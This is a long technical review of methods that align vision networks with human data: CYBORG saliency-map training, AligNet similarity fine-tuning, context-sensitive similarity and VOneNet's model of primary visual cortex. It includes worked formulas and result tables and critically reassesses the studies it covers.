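A class activation map (CAM) shows which locations in an image support a particular label. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, one for each filter. The final layer of the network has a weight for every combination of filter and label. Multiplying each feature map fₙ by its weight wₙ for the correct label, and adding up the results, gives the CAM:

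s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N.

A CAM is coarse, dividing an ordinary input image into only 7 × 7 cells in a ResNet-50. However, the network produces it while classifying the image, so training does not require the second derivatives that the harmonizer needs.

The loss for one image is

L = (1 − α) ‖h − s‖² − α log p,

where h is the human map, shrunk to the size of the CAM, s is the CAM scaled from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The first term is the squared distance between the two maps, and the second is the usual classification loss. The setting α controls the balance between them, and the original study fixed it at 0.5.

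Suppose a CAM has four cells, covering the hair, eyes, mouth and background, and people marked the eyes and mouth, so h = (0, 1, 1, 0). One filter responds with (0, 2, 1, 0) and another with (3, 0, 0, 1). If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the CAM is (1.5, 2, 1, 0.5), which becomes (0.67, 1, 0.33, 0) after scaling. The squared distance between the scaled CAM and the human map is 0.89. If training reduces the second weight to 0, the network no longer uses the filter that responds to hair, and the distance falls to 0.25. With p = 0.9 in both cases, the total loss falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

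### Faces from other generators

The test set had 100,000 real faces and 100,000 synthetic ones from each of six generators. One of the six, StyleGAN2, also produced about half of the synthetic training faces, although Boyd and colleagues describe all six as absent from training. The table therefore averages the team's results over the other five. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as in the pneumonia study, where guessing gives 0.5. The team trained each network ten times, starting from ImageNet weights.

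| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, 7 times the data | CYBORG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.513 | 0.577 | 0.636 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.541 | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Inception v3 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.691 |
| Xception | 0.679 | 0.553 | 0.718 |

Human maps improved the average score for all four CNNs, but the detectors remained poor. No CYBORG network scored above 0.513 on faces from one generator, StarGANv2.

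Boyd and colleagues conclude that even seven times as much ordinary data cannot match the human maps. These averages support that conclusion, but the larger dataset gave better results in four of the 24 individual comparisons, all on StyleGAN2 or its close relative StyleGAN2-ADA. The extra images came from the same sources as the original ones, and they lowered the average score for two networks, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a more varied training set could do.

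### Irises and chest X-rays

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two more tasks. The first was detecting fake or abnormal irises, such as printed photographs, glass eyes and textured contact lenses, using 765 training images annotated by people without special training. The second was detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays, using 1,988 training images with eye-tracking data from radiologists. The data were recorded while the radiologists wrote their reports, so the saliency maps required no extra work from them.

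The researchers also estimated how much ordinary training data would match the gain from the human maps. They needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many iris images and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many X-rays, depending on the network. For faces, even ten times as many images were not enough. These ratios apply to small training sets, and the team did not try to beat the best systems trained on plentiful data.

### Whether the maps need to be human

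Any extra term in the loss makes it harder for a network to fit its training data closely. This effect, called regularisation, can help the network on new data whatever the term contains. If regularisation explains the gains from CYBORG, meaningless maps should work about as well as human ones.

This happened in visual question answering. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports the experiment with inverted maps mentioned in the previous section. It used a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so a network that guesses from the wording of the question does badly. Accuracy was 40.1% without maps. Human maps raised it to 48.2% with one training method (HINT) and 49.1% with another (SCR). Random maps raised it to 48.1% and 49.1%, and drawing new random maps on every pass through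 the data made no difference.

Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the maps with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. They applied it to just 1% of the training examples and reached 48.9% accuracy. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, which suggests that they worked by weakening habits learned from the wording. On a dataset where those habits remain useful, training with human maps reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

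*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) disputes this kind of test. It points out that for many of the questions, the network's input lacks the relevant visual information, so even the right region can't provide the answer, and that this hides the benefit of good maps. This could explain why human maps did no better than random ones, but not why random ones helped so much.

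Boyd and colleagues ran a similar control for image classification in their 2024 study, replacing the human maps with random noise, inverted human maps, or a blob in the centre of the picture. They also tried automatic outlines of the whole face, iris or chest region. The table gives the average AUC of a DenseNet-121, a ResNet-50 and an Inception v3.

| Map used in training | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
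|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human map | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Central blob | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |
| Automatic outline | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Human map | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |

The objection is largely right for faces, the task for which the team invented CYBORG. Random noise produced almost half as much gain as human maps, and the central blob did better than human maps in all three networks. Inverted maps also helped two of the three, although the paper's text describes them as worse than no maps. Boyd and colleagues say the blob succeeded because they had aligned and cropped the images so that the inner face was always in the middle. A network could therefore get the whole benefit by learning to focus on the middle of the image, which requires no human annotations.

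Regularisation cannot explain the results for irises and X-rays. On both tasks, human maps beat every alternative, and noise helped very little or did harm. Inverted maps reduced the X-ray networks to chance performance. On X-rays, however, human maps scored only 0.022 higher than no maps and 0.016 higher than automatic outlines. With human maps and outlines, the researchers tuned α and the distance measure for each network and task, but they describe no such tuning for the other three kinds of map, which may have put those maps at a disadvantage.

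The fixation-map study included a control that paired each image with the human map of a different image. None of these controls does that, so part of the remaining gain may come from where people usually look in an iris or X-ray, rather than from information specific to each image.

### Reducing the number of annotations

Human maps are expensive, so several researchers have trained networks to produce more of them. In *Teaching AI to Teach*, Crum, Boyd and colleagues (2023) trained "teacher" networks on a few human maps and used their output to train "student" networks on further images. In *Increasing Interpretability of Neural Networks By Approximating Human Visual Saliency*, Boyd, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with active learning, in which a network selects the next images for people to label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain.

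The method trains two networks side by side with the CYBORG loss. One has α = 0.9, which favours correct labels, and selects the next images. The other has α = 0.1, which favours matching the human maps. People supply labels and maps for the first 20% of the training images. After that, they supply only labels, and the second network generates the maps. Both networks continue to train on the growing collection.

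The team tested this on birds, flowers, food, skin lesions and a subset of ImageNet. With 80% fewer human maps, the results were close to those of networks trained with a map for every image. The method also worked with a transformer. The team also tried the neural harmonizer, but with at most a few thousand training images, it neither brought the networks closer to the human maps nor preserved their accuracy.

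The paper reports that human maps made networks up to 30% more interpretable, but it defines interpretability as closeness to the human map. The team took the strongest pixels in the CAM, as many as the human mask contains, and calculated what share fell inside the mask. Training rewards this kind of overlap, and no one tested whether people could understand or predict the networks' decisions any better. In at least one dataset, the ImageNet subset, the masks outline whole objects, so a high score there means that the network relies on the object and not the background. This helps avoid shortcuts, but it is much less specific than matching the features people use. Accuracy was about the same with and without the maps.

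### Misleading maps and newer results

A CAM can also highlight regions that a network doesn't use. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks whose CAMs pointed to the edges of the picture, which earlier work had shown need not reduce accuracy. This is possible because a decision between two labels depends on the difference between their scores. A region that is equally strong in the CAMs for "real" and "fake" therefore has no effect on the answer.

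Piland and colleagues therefore tried to correct this flaw in the map with three losses that use the CAMs of both labels. The gain was clear only on synthetic faces, where two of the losses raised the AUC from 0.602 with the usual CYBORG-style loss to 0.651. On irises, the best of the three reached 0.790 against 0.786 for the usual loss, a negligible difference given how much the results varied. On chest X-rays, all three did slightly worse than the usual loss.

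The type of human data may matter more. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) compared hand annotations with eye tracking on what appear to be the same 765 iris images as in the 2024 study. They repeatedly trained the network without one of seven types of fake or abnormal iris, then tested it on the omitted type. With the detector set to reject 1% of real irises, an ordinary DenseNet-121 let through 77.8% of the unfamiliar type on average. Eye-tracking maps lowered this rate by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on how the team processed them, while hand annotations raised it by 1 to 3 points.

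The failure of hand annotations is surprising after their success in 2024, but this test is harder and measures only performance with very few false alarms. Dowling and colleagues suggest that people's eyes pick up subtle cues that they do not mark by hand. However, the eye-tracking participants included experts, which could also explain the difference. Results also varied widely around the average. Eye tracking reduced the error on printed irises by 27 to 36 points but increased it by 8 to 22 points on printed irises with contact lenses.

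In medical imaging, some recent methods still align a network's map with a map of a radiologist's gaze. The loss in *Eyes on the Image* (2025), for example, compares the two maps in four ways, including the distance between their centres. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) instead gives the network the gaze itself, as a sequence of where the radiologist looked, when and for how long. On about 1,000 chest X-rays with three possible diagnoses, this network was right in 84.1% of cases, compared with 77.6% for an earlier method that aligned CAMs with gaze. Pretraining on a large X-ray collection may account for part of that difference. The network also needs a radiologist to look at every new X-ray it classifies, whereas a network trained with CYBORG uses human data only during training.

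## AligNet: teaching networks which objects people find similar

AligNet uses human data about which objects resemble one another, whereas the neural harmonizer and CYBORG use human data about where the evidence in a picture lies. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, note that a network that can identify hundreds of car models might still miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common. When shown a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the tested networks picked the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

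Training on labels does little to prevent this, because it does not determine which categories end up close together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed AligNet to correct the arrangement of categories in already trained networks, and described it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

### THINGS and the first attempts

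The human data come from THINGS, a collection of object photographs. In the accompanying odd-one-out task, 12,340 people saw three photographs at a time and picked the one least like the others. They made 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, each shown in a single photograph. For a network, the two images it represents as most similar form a pair, and the third is its choice. Guessing would match the human choice in 33.3% of cases, and the noise ceiling is 66.67%. Because the triplets are random, most contain three quite different things, so the choices mainly reflect broad categories such as animals, food and tools.

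Researchers had tried to fit networks to similarity judgments before AligNet. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) kept a network's features and learned only how much weight to give each when comparing two images. AligNet's direct forerunner is gLocal, which Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. It multiplies each representation by a matrix W and adds a constant, both chosen so that the resulting similarities predict the THINGS choices.

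Fitting W to the human choices alone made the network much less useful. The gLocal loss therefore has a second term, which penalises changes that the transformation makes to each ImageNet picture's similarities to all the others, especially its close neighbours. The table gives results for a large CLIP network. Five-shot accuracy is its average accuracy on new classification tasks with five labelled examples per category. The last column is the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour stayed the same.

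| Transformation | Match with THINGS choices | Five-shot accuracy | Nearest neighbour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 67.7% | – |
| Fitted to human choices only | 60.1% | 47.6% | 12.2% |
| gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 76.3% |

The network could thus gain almost all of the available agreement with people without losing the fine distinctions it had learned. It also got better at anomaly detection, or spotting pictures that do not belong to a given category. When the researchers replaced the human choices with deliberately different ones as a control, the transformation either had no effect or made the network substantially worse, so the gains depended on which choices people had made.

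But gLocal did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suggested that these networks may not represent the concepts people use to organise objects. If so, rearranging their output could not reveal those concepts.

### How AligNet works

Changing all of a network's weights could teach it things that a rearrangement cannot, but THINGS has too few pictures for that. When the AligNet team fine-tuned networks directly on the THINGS choices, the networks overfitted. Their accuracy on ImageNet when given one example per category fell below its starting level in almost every setting. The team therefore used the human choices to adapt one strong network, the teacher, which then labeled millions of new triplets for training other networks, the students.

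The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images and their captions. The team froze its weights and learned only a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the representation of an image. The similarity S of two images is the dot product of their transformed representations (the products of the matching numbers, added up). For images i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

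q(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

A single human choice does not show whether the decision was easy or nearly a toss-up. The team first fitted a statistical model called VICE to the THINGS choices. VICE estimates how likely people are to choose each of the three pairs, and these estimates, written p\*, became the target. The loss for the teacher's transformation is

L_teacher = average over triplets of Σ p\* log(p\* / q) + λ ‖W − wI‖².

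The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the second term, I is the identity matrix and w is the average of W's diagonal entries. λ controls the strength of this second term, which keeps the transformation close to a plain rescaling and so helps preserve the teacher's finer distinctions. The transformation raised the teacher's match with the THINGS choices from 44.2% to 61.7%.

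The team then ran the ImageNet training pictures through the adapted teacher and grouped the resulting representations with k-means, a standard clustering method. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another, and the teacher supplied probabilities for the three pairs in every triplet. No person judged these triplets, so all human influence on them comes through the teacher's transformation.

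Finally, the team fine-tuned the students on these triplets, this time allowing all the weights to change:

L_student = average over triplets of Σ p_T log(p_T / p_S) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, θ is the student's current weights, and θ₀ is its weights before fine-tuning. The last term penalises large changes from θ₀, so that the student keeps what it learned before fine-tuning. AligNet divides the student's similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

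Suppose the triplet is the fox, the cat and the starfish. The similarities below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the student's are already divided by 100.

| Most similar pair | Teacher: similarity | Teacher: probability | Student before: similarity | Student before: probability | Student after: similarity | Student after: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 3.0 | 0.79 | 2.0 | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
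| Fox and starfish | 1.0 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Cat and starfish | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The teacher's first probability is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e¹) = 20.1 / 25.5 = 0.79. Before training, the student treats the fox and the starfish as the closest pair, so its odd one out is the cat. The KL divergence is

0.79 log(0.79 / 0.23) + 0.11 log(0.11 / 0.63) + 0.11 log(0.11 / 0.14) ≈ 0.75.

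After training, the student picks the starfish as the odd one out, and the divergence is about 0.02. It would be zero if the student gave the pair of fox and cat a probability of 0.79. If the target were just "starfish", the loss would keep pushing this probability towards 1, and the student would learn to give one answer a probability near 1 even for triplets on which people disagree.

### Agreement with people

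The main results come from seven student networks. Three are vision transformers of different sizes trained to classify ImageNet images. DINOv1 and DINOv2 were trained on images without labels, and CapPa was trained to write captions. The seventh is a smaller SigLIP. The students matched between 35% and 51% of the THINGS choices before fine-tuning and between 59% and 63% afterwards.

For a more independent test, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people in a dataset called Levels. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's choice counts as correct if it matches the majority's.

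| Triplets in Levels | Students before | Students after | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 41–63% | 59–63% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89.2% |

On coarse triplets, every student scored above the human reliability score, but the two were calculated differently. The team compared each person's choice with the majority of the other four people, and each network's choice with the majority of all five. Suppose three people pick the starfish, one the cat and one the fox. Only the three who picked the starfish agree with the majority of the others, so human reliability on this triplet is 60%. A network that picks the starfish scores 100%. A network that has learned the typical answer can therefore exceed human reliability without being better than people at judging similarity, which makes the human score a poor ceiling for networks.

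The gains on fine triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 did not improve. The researchers were surprised to find any improvement here, because THINGS has only one picture of each object and so contains no direct information about how people compare two pictures of the same kind of thing. In an older set of similarity ratings, fine-tuning improved the match within animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables.

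The team also tested two chatbot models, both since superseded. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on 61.3% of coarse triplets, 61.3% of fine ones and 89.9% of boundary ones. It did worse than the AligNet students on coarse and boundary triplets but better than five of the seven on fine ones, so the paper's description of it as falling short of them is only partly right.

Networks trained on ecoset, the set of everyday categories used in the developmental diet study, had no clear advantage over ImageNet networks either. The AligNet team reports that they did worse in most settings, but its figures for four network designs and three kinds of triplet show them doing better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in six. The ImageNet networks also had an advantage because the Levels pictures come from ImageNet.

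The students' uncertainty also came closer to people's. People took a median of 2.0 seconds over boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds over coarse ones, and they were slower on triplets they disagreed about more. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. On coarse triplets, the correlation between this entropy and human response times was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was about 0.5 according to the paper's main text, but close to 0.4 according to the supplement. Response time is only a rough measure of uncertainty, since its correlation with disagreement between people was between 0.33 and 0.44.

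In the students' representations, pictures from the same narrow category moved closer together, and pictures from different broad categories moved apart. In one ImageNet classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits of similar colour or texture before fine-tuning, and close to other animals afterwards. The students' representations also became much more similar to one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in networks without such training, where the properties that many networks share are mostly ones that people can name.

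Fine-tuning all the weights helped the ImageNet classifiers most, the kind of network that gLocal had failed to help consistently. For the medium-sized classifier, transforming only the output raised the match with THINGS from 35% to 45%, while full AligNet training raised it to 60%. SigLIP reached 61.5% with the transformation alone and 62.5% with full training, so a network trained on images and captions evidently already contains most of the necessary information.

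### Learning from few examples and coping with change

To check whether better agreement with people made the networks worse at other tasks, the AligNet team froze the students and trained a simple classifier on their representations, using only one labelled picture per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, which covered four students and ten datasets. The largest relative gain was on a dataset of pet breeds, where DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level. Larger networks benefited more. With ten pictures per category, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for the smallest ImageNet classifier and 8.3 points for the largest.

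BREEDS tests how classifiers handle a distribution shift, such as learning the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then having to recognise poodles and German shepherds as dogs. AligNet training improved every student on all four BREEDS datasets. However, BREEDS takes its pictures from ImageNet, which also supplied the pictures for the AligNet triplets. The final classifier had not been trained on poodles, but the network beneath it had been trained on triplets that probably placed poodles near other dogs. A network trained on the AligNet triplets alone, starting from random weights, did about as well as the other students on two of the four datasets, but reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for the SigLIP student. The BREEDS results are therefore a good sign that AligNet teaches broad categories, but weaker evidence that the students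 would handle objects they were not trained on.

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that people recognise but networks tend to get wrong. The paper calls them adversarial, although that term usually refers to altered images. Accuracy on these photographs rose for every student in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points, but often remained low. Even after AligNet training, the medium-sized ImageNet classifier was right on only 15.2% of them.

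The benefits for other changes were smaller. Averaged over the networks, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on common corruptions and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP networks got slightly worse on both. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, gained almost nothing on such tests or lost accuracy. One comparison on corruptions in the supplement gives 34.3% for an ordinary vision transformer and 72.3% for one with AligNet training, but most of this gap probably reflects differences in training or scoring, because the first figure comes from another group's survey. The researchers do not expect AligNet to help when corruption or an artistic style causes the error.

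### Human judgments or a strong teacher

Every student learned from a larger network trained on a vast number of captioned images. Training a smaller network to copy a larger one, called distillation, often helps the smaller one even if the larger one has no human similarity data. The AligNet team therefore used the original teacher, without the transformation fitted to THINGS, to make a second set of triplets called UnaligNet. Students trained on UnaligNet followed the same procedure, but without the influence of human odd-one-out choices.

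The table shows the paper's results averaged over the seven students. Distillation without human data accounts for about a third of the gain on THINGS, somewhat under half on coarse triplets, and about two-thirds on the other two kinds of triplet.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| Levels, coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
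| Levels, fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Levels, boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

The averages combine very different results. The largest ImageNet classifier rose from 35.5% to 57.8% on coarse triplets after copying the unadapted teacher. DINOv2, which began with the best match to people, fell from 57.4% to 49.4% after the same training and reached 68.6% only with the human data.

A further experiment tested whether the human data had changed the representations in a way that people would recognise. The researchers took two versions of the same classifier, one trained on AligNet and the other on UnaligNet, and chose the 200 pairs of same-category pictures on which the two versions disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in meaning, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and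 at −0.12 with the UnaligNet version's. The UnaligNet version tended to separate pictures of the same kind of object, perhaps because one was in colour and the other in black and white. Because the pairs were chosen for disagreement, the correlations exaggerate how much the versions differ on ordinary pictures, but the AligNet version clearly matched people's judgments better.

For practical tasks, the human data mattered much less. With one labelled example per category, AligNet students had a small but statistically significant advantage over UnaligNet students, doing better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. The paper attributes most of the improvement in few-shot learning to the teacher and the distillation method. Random triplets gave clearly worse results than triplets with two pictures from one group, but groups based on ImageNet labels worked as well as groups found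 by clustering.

The paper does not report the UnaligNet control for BREEDS or ImageNet-A. Some students outperformed the teacher on one BREEDS dataset, which the researchers take as a sign that the human data played a larger part there. That is possible, but training on well-chosen triplets might have the same effect without human data. Robustness did improve, but it is still unknown how much of the improvement comes from human judgments.

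### Whether human-like similarity helps in general

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured how well 491 existing networks matched more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They expected networks with either high or low alignment to learn new categories from few examples better than networks in between, a U-shaped relationship.

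Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a cat?" Because the two represent objects differently, there is a probability ε that an answer is the wrong way round for the student. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

If ε is 0.1, each answer carries about 0.53 bits, so the student needs roughly two answers for each useful bit. If ε is 0.4, an answer carries only 0.03 bits, and the student needs more than thirty. At 0.5 the answers carry no information. At 0.9 they carry 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them.

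The results had roughly the predicted shape. The table gives average accuracy for the five networks with the highest alignment, the five nearest the average alignment, and the five with the lowest. Alignment here is the Pearson correlation between human and network similarities.

| Test pictures | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
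| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Other explanations for this shape are possible. The theory places the low point where human and network disagree on half of all comparisons, but the experiment measured each network's distance from the average of the 491, which may be elsewhere. One family of networks, BEiT, may also account for much of the left side of the U, because its members all had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. After a correction for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, a network's distance from average alignment had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.24 with its accuracy on these three tests. The relationship with few-shot learning was weaker on clothing images and handwritten digits than on photographs of objects, where it explained about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy.

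Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared networks that differed in many ways, so they could not show that alignment caused the better results. AligNet changes the alignment of a given network, which is a more direct test, and its UnaligNet control suggests that the causal effect on few-shot learning is small. Both studies agree that high alignment is not necessary for good performance. (Coarse similarity judgments may matter in another way, since in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a comparison of six networks covered later, agreement with them went along with interpretability.)

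The effect may also depend on which kind of similarity a network learns. The NIGHTS dataset has 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024), each with a reference picture and two computer-generated variations of it. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference, so their answers depend mostly on visual details, whereas the answers in THINGS depend mostly on what the objects are. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes a simple loss for training on such choices:

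L = max(0, m − d),

where d is how much closer the network places the chosen variation to the reference than the rejected one, and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the chosen variation is closer by at least m, so the network has no reason to separate the two any further.

Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested networks that had learned from human judgments of this visual kind through a method called DreamSim. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), these networks did better than unaligned ones at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, and segmentation (marking out the regions of a picture). All three tasks depend on visual detail, and the AligNet paper tests none of them. AligNet training only slightly changed the students' agreement with people on a test of low-level similarity that used small distorted image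 patches, and DINOv1 got worse on part of that test. Training on one kind of similarity therefore seems unlikely to bring all the benefits of the other, but a proper test would have to train the same network on each.

### Similarity that depends on context

AligNet gives each picture one fixed representation, so two pictures are always equally similar to each other. People's judgments are more flexible. Given a dog, a horse pulling a cart, and a canoe, one could group the horse and cart with the dog, as animals, or with the canoe, as means of transport. The AligNet team names the lack of context as a limitation of its method, and several of its members addressed it in a later study. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added a context picture that changes how the network compares the other three. Their formula for the similarity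 of images i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the transformed representations, scaled to length 1, and A_c is a matrix that a small network calculates from the context picture. The matrix gives more weight to some properties and less to others.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the horse and cart (0.6, 0.8) and the canoe (0, 1). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", these similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. People also chose the canoe when they saw these pictures with a deer.

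The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones. The rejected picture counts as the odd one out, and the query is the context. The table gives the share of these triplets that each network got right. The middle column is for networks whose representations the team adjusted to the new task without using the context picture.

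| Network | Unadjusted | Adjusted, without context | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet classifier with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The results for the unadjusted networks show that the benefit of AligNet training carries over to human judgments from a different experiment. The training helped the ImageNet classifier most, and its AligNet version kept a large advantage after the adjustment. For SigLIP, the advantage nearly disappeared once both versions had been adjusted and given the context.

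Adding context improved every network's predictions of people's choices by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the design of the task makes this gain hard to interpret. People chose the two pictures for their similarity to the query, not to each other, and the networks without context never received the query. A much simpler method, picking whichever of the three pictures is least like the query, might also do well. Born and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the two chosen pictures resemble each other when they formed the triplets, but they do not report how well this simpler method does. The results therefore show that the query helps to predict people's choices, but not that people reweigh the properties of objects as the formula does.

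## VOneNet and networks trained on recordings from visual cortex

AligNet learns from the choices people make, while other researchers have based networks on the visual system behind those choices. In primates, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges at a particular angle. Later areas process the signals further, ending with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, whose activity predicts very accurately which objects an animal will recognise. Researchers can rarely record from many single neurons in people, so they use data from monkeys and mice.

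Researchers have used these data to build a fixed model of V1 into the front of a network, as in VOneNet, and to train networks so that their representations resemble activity recorded from an animal's brain.

### How VOneNet imitates V1

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 CNNs with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1 (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*). The better a network predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate it was on adversarial examples (a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). The team therefore built VOneNets by replacing the first block of several CNNs with a model of V1, the VOneBlock, and training the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual.

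The VOneBlock starts with 512 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in a small patch of the image. The filter is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

G(x, y) = exp[−½(u²/σᵤ² + v²/σᵥ²)] cos(2πfu + φ) / (2πσᵤσᵥ).

Here u and v are the coordinates x and y after rotation to the filter's angle, f sets how narrow the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and σᵤ and σᵥ set the size of the patch. The VOneBlock draws these settings at random from the ranges neuroscientists have measured in monkeys, and training never changes them, whereas an ordinary CNN learns its first filters.

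Half of the filters feed "simple cells" and half feed "complex cells", after two types of neuron in V1. A simple cell passes on a filter's response r if it is positive and otherwise gives 0. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

simple = max(0, r₁), complex = √[(r₁² + r₂²) / 2].

Suppose a striped pattern lines up exactly with the first filter, so r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0. The simple cell gives 1 and the complex cell gives 0.71. If the pattern moves by half a cycle, r₁ becomes −1. The simple cell now gives 0, but the complex cell still gives 0.71. The complex cell therefore signals that stripes are present regardless of their exact position.

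Finally, the VOneBlock adds random noise, because a real neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. The variance of the noise equals the size of the response. The team scaled the responses to match the average for a V1 neuron, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57, so it is typically larger than the signal. The noise stays on during both training and use.

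### Gains against attacks and corruptions

The table gives the team's results for ResNet-50. The attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD) at two strengths under each of three types of limit on how much the image can change. Under one of these limits, the stronger attack can change each pixel by up to 1/255, which is one brightness level. The third network was trained with both stylized pictures and noise designed to confuse it.

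| Network | Undamaged images | Attacked images | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Trained on noise and stylized pictures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The VOneBlock helped almost as much as adversarial training against these weak attacks, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary images much less. It also helped AlexNet and CORnet-S. The overall gain on common corruptions was only 1.2 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between types of corruption. For example, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on images with fog.

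Dapello, Marques and colleagues removed parts of the VOneBlock one at a time to find out which mattered. Without noise, accuracy on attacked images dropped by 30.6 points, most of the 34.7-point gain, while accuracy on corrupted and undamaged images improved slightly. But adding only noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the VOneBlock's combined improvement on attacks and corruptions. Removing the simple cells did the most harm on corrupted images, lowering accuracy by 4.8 points.

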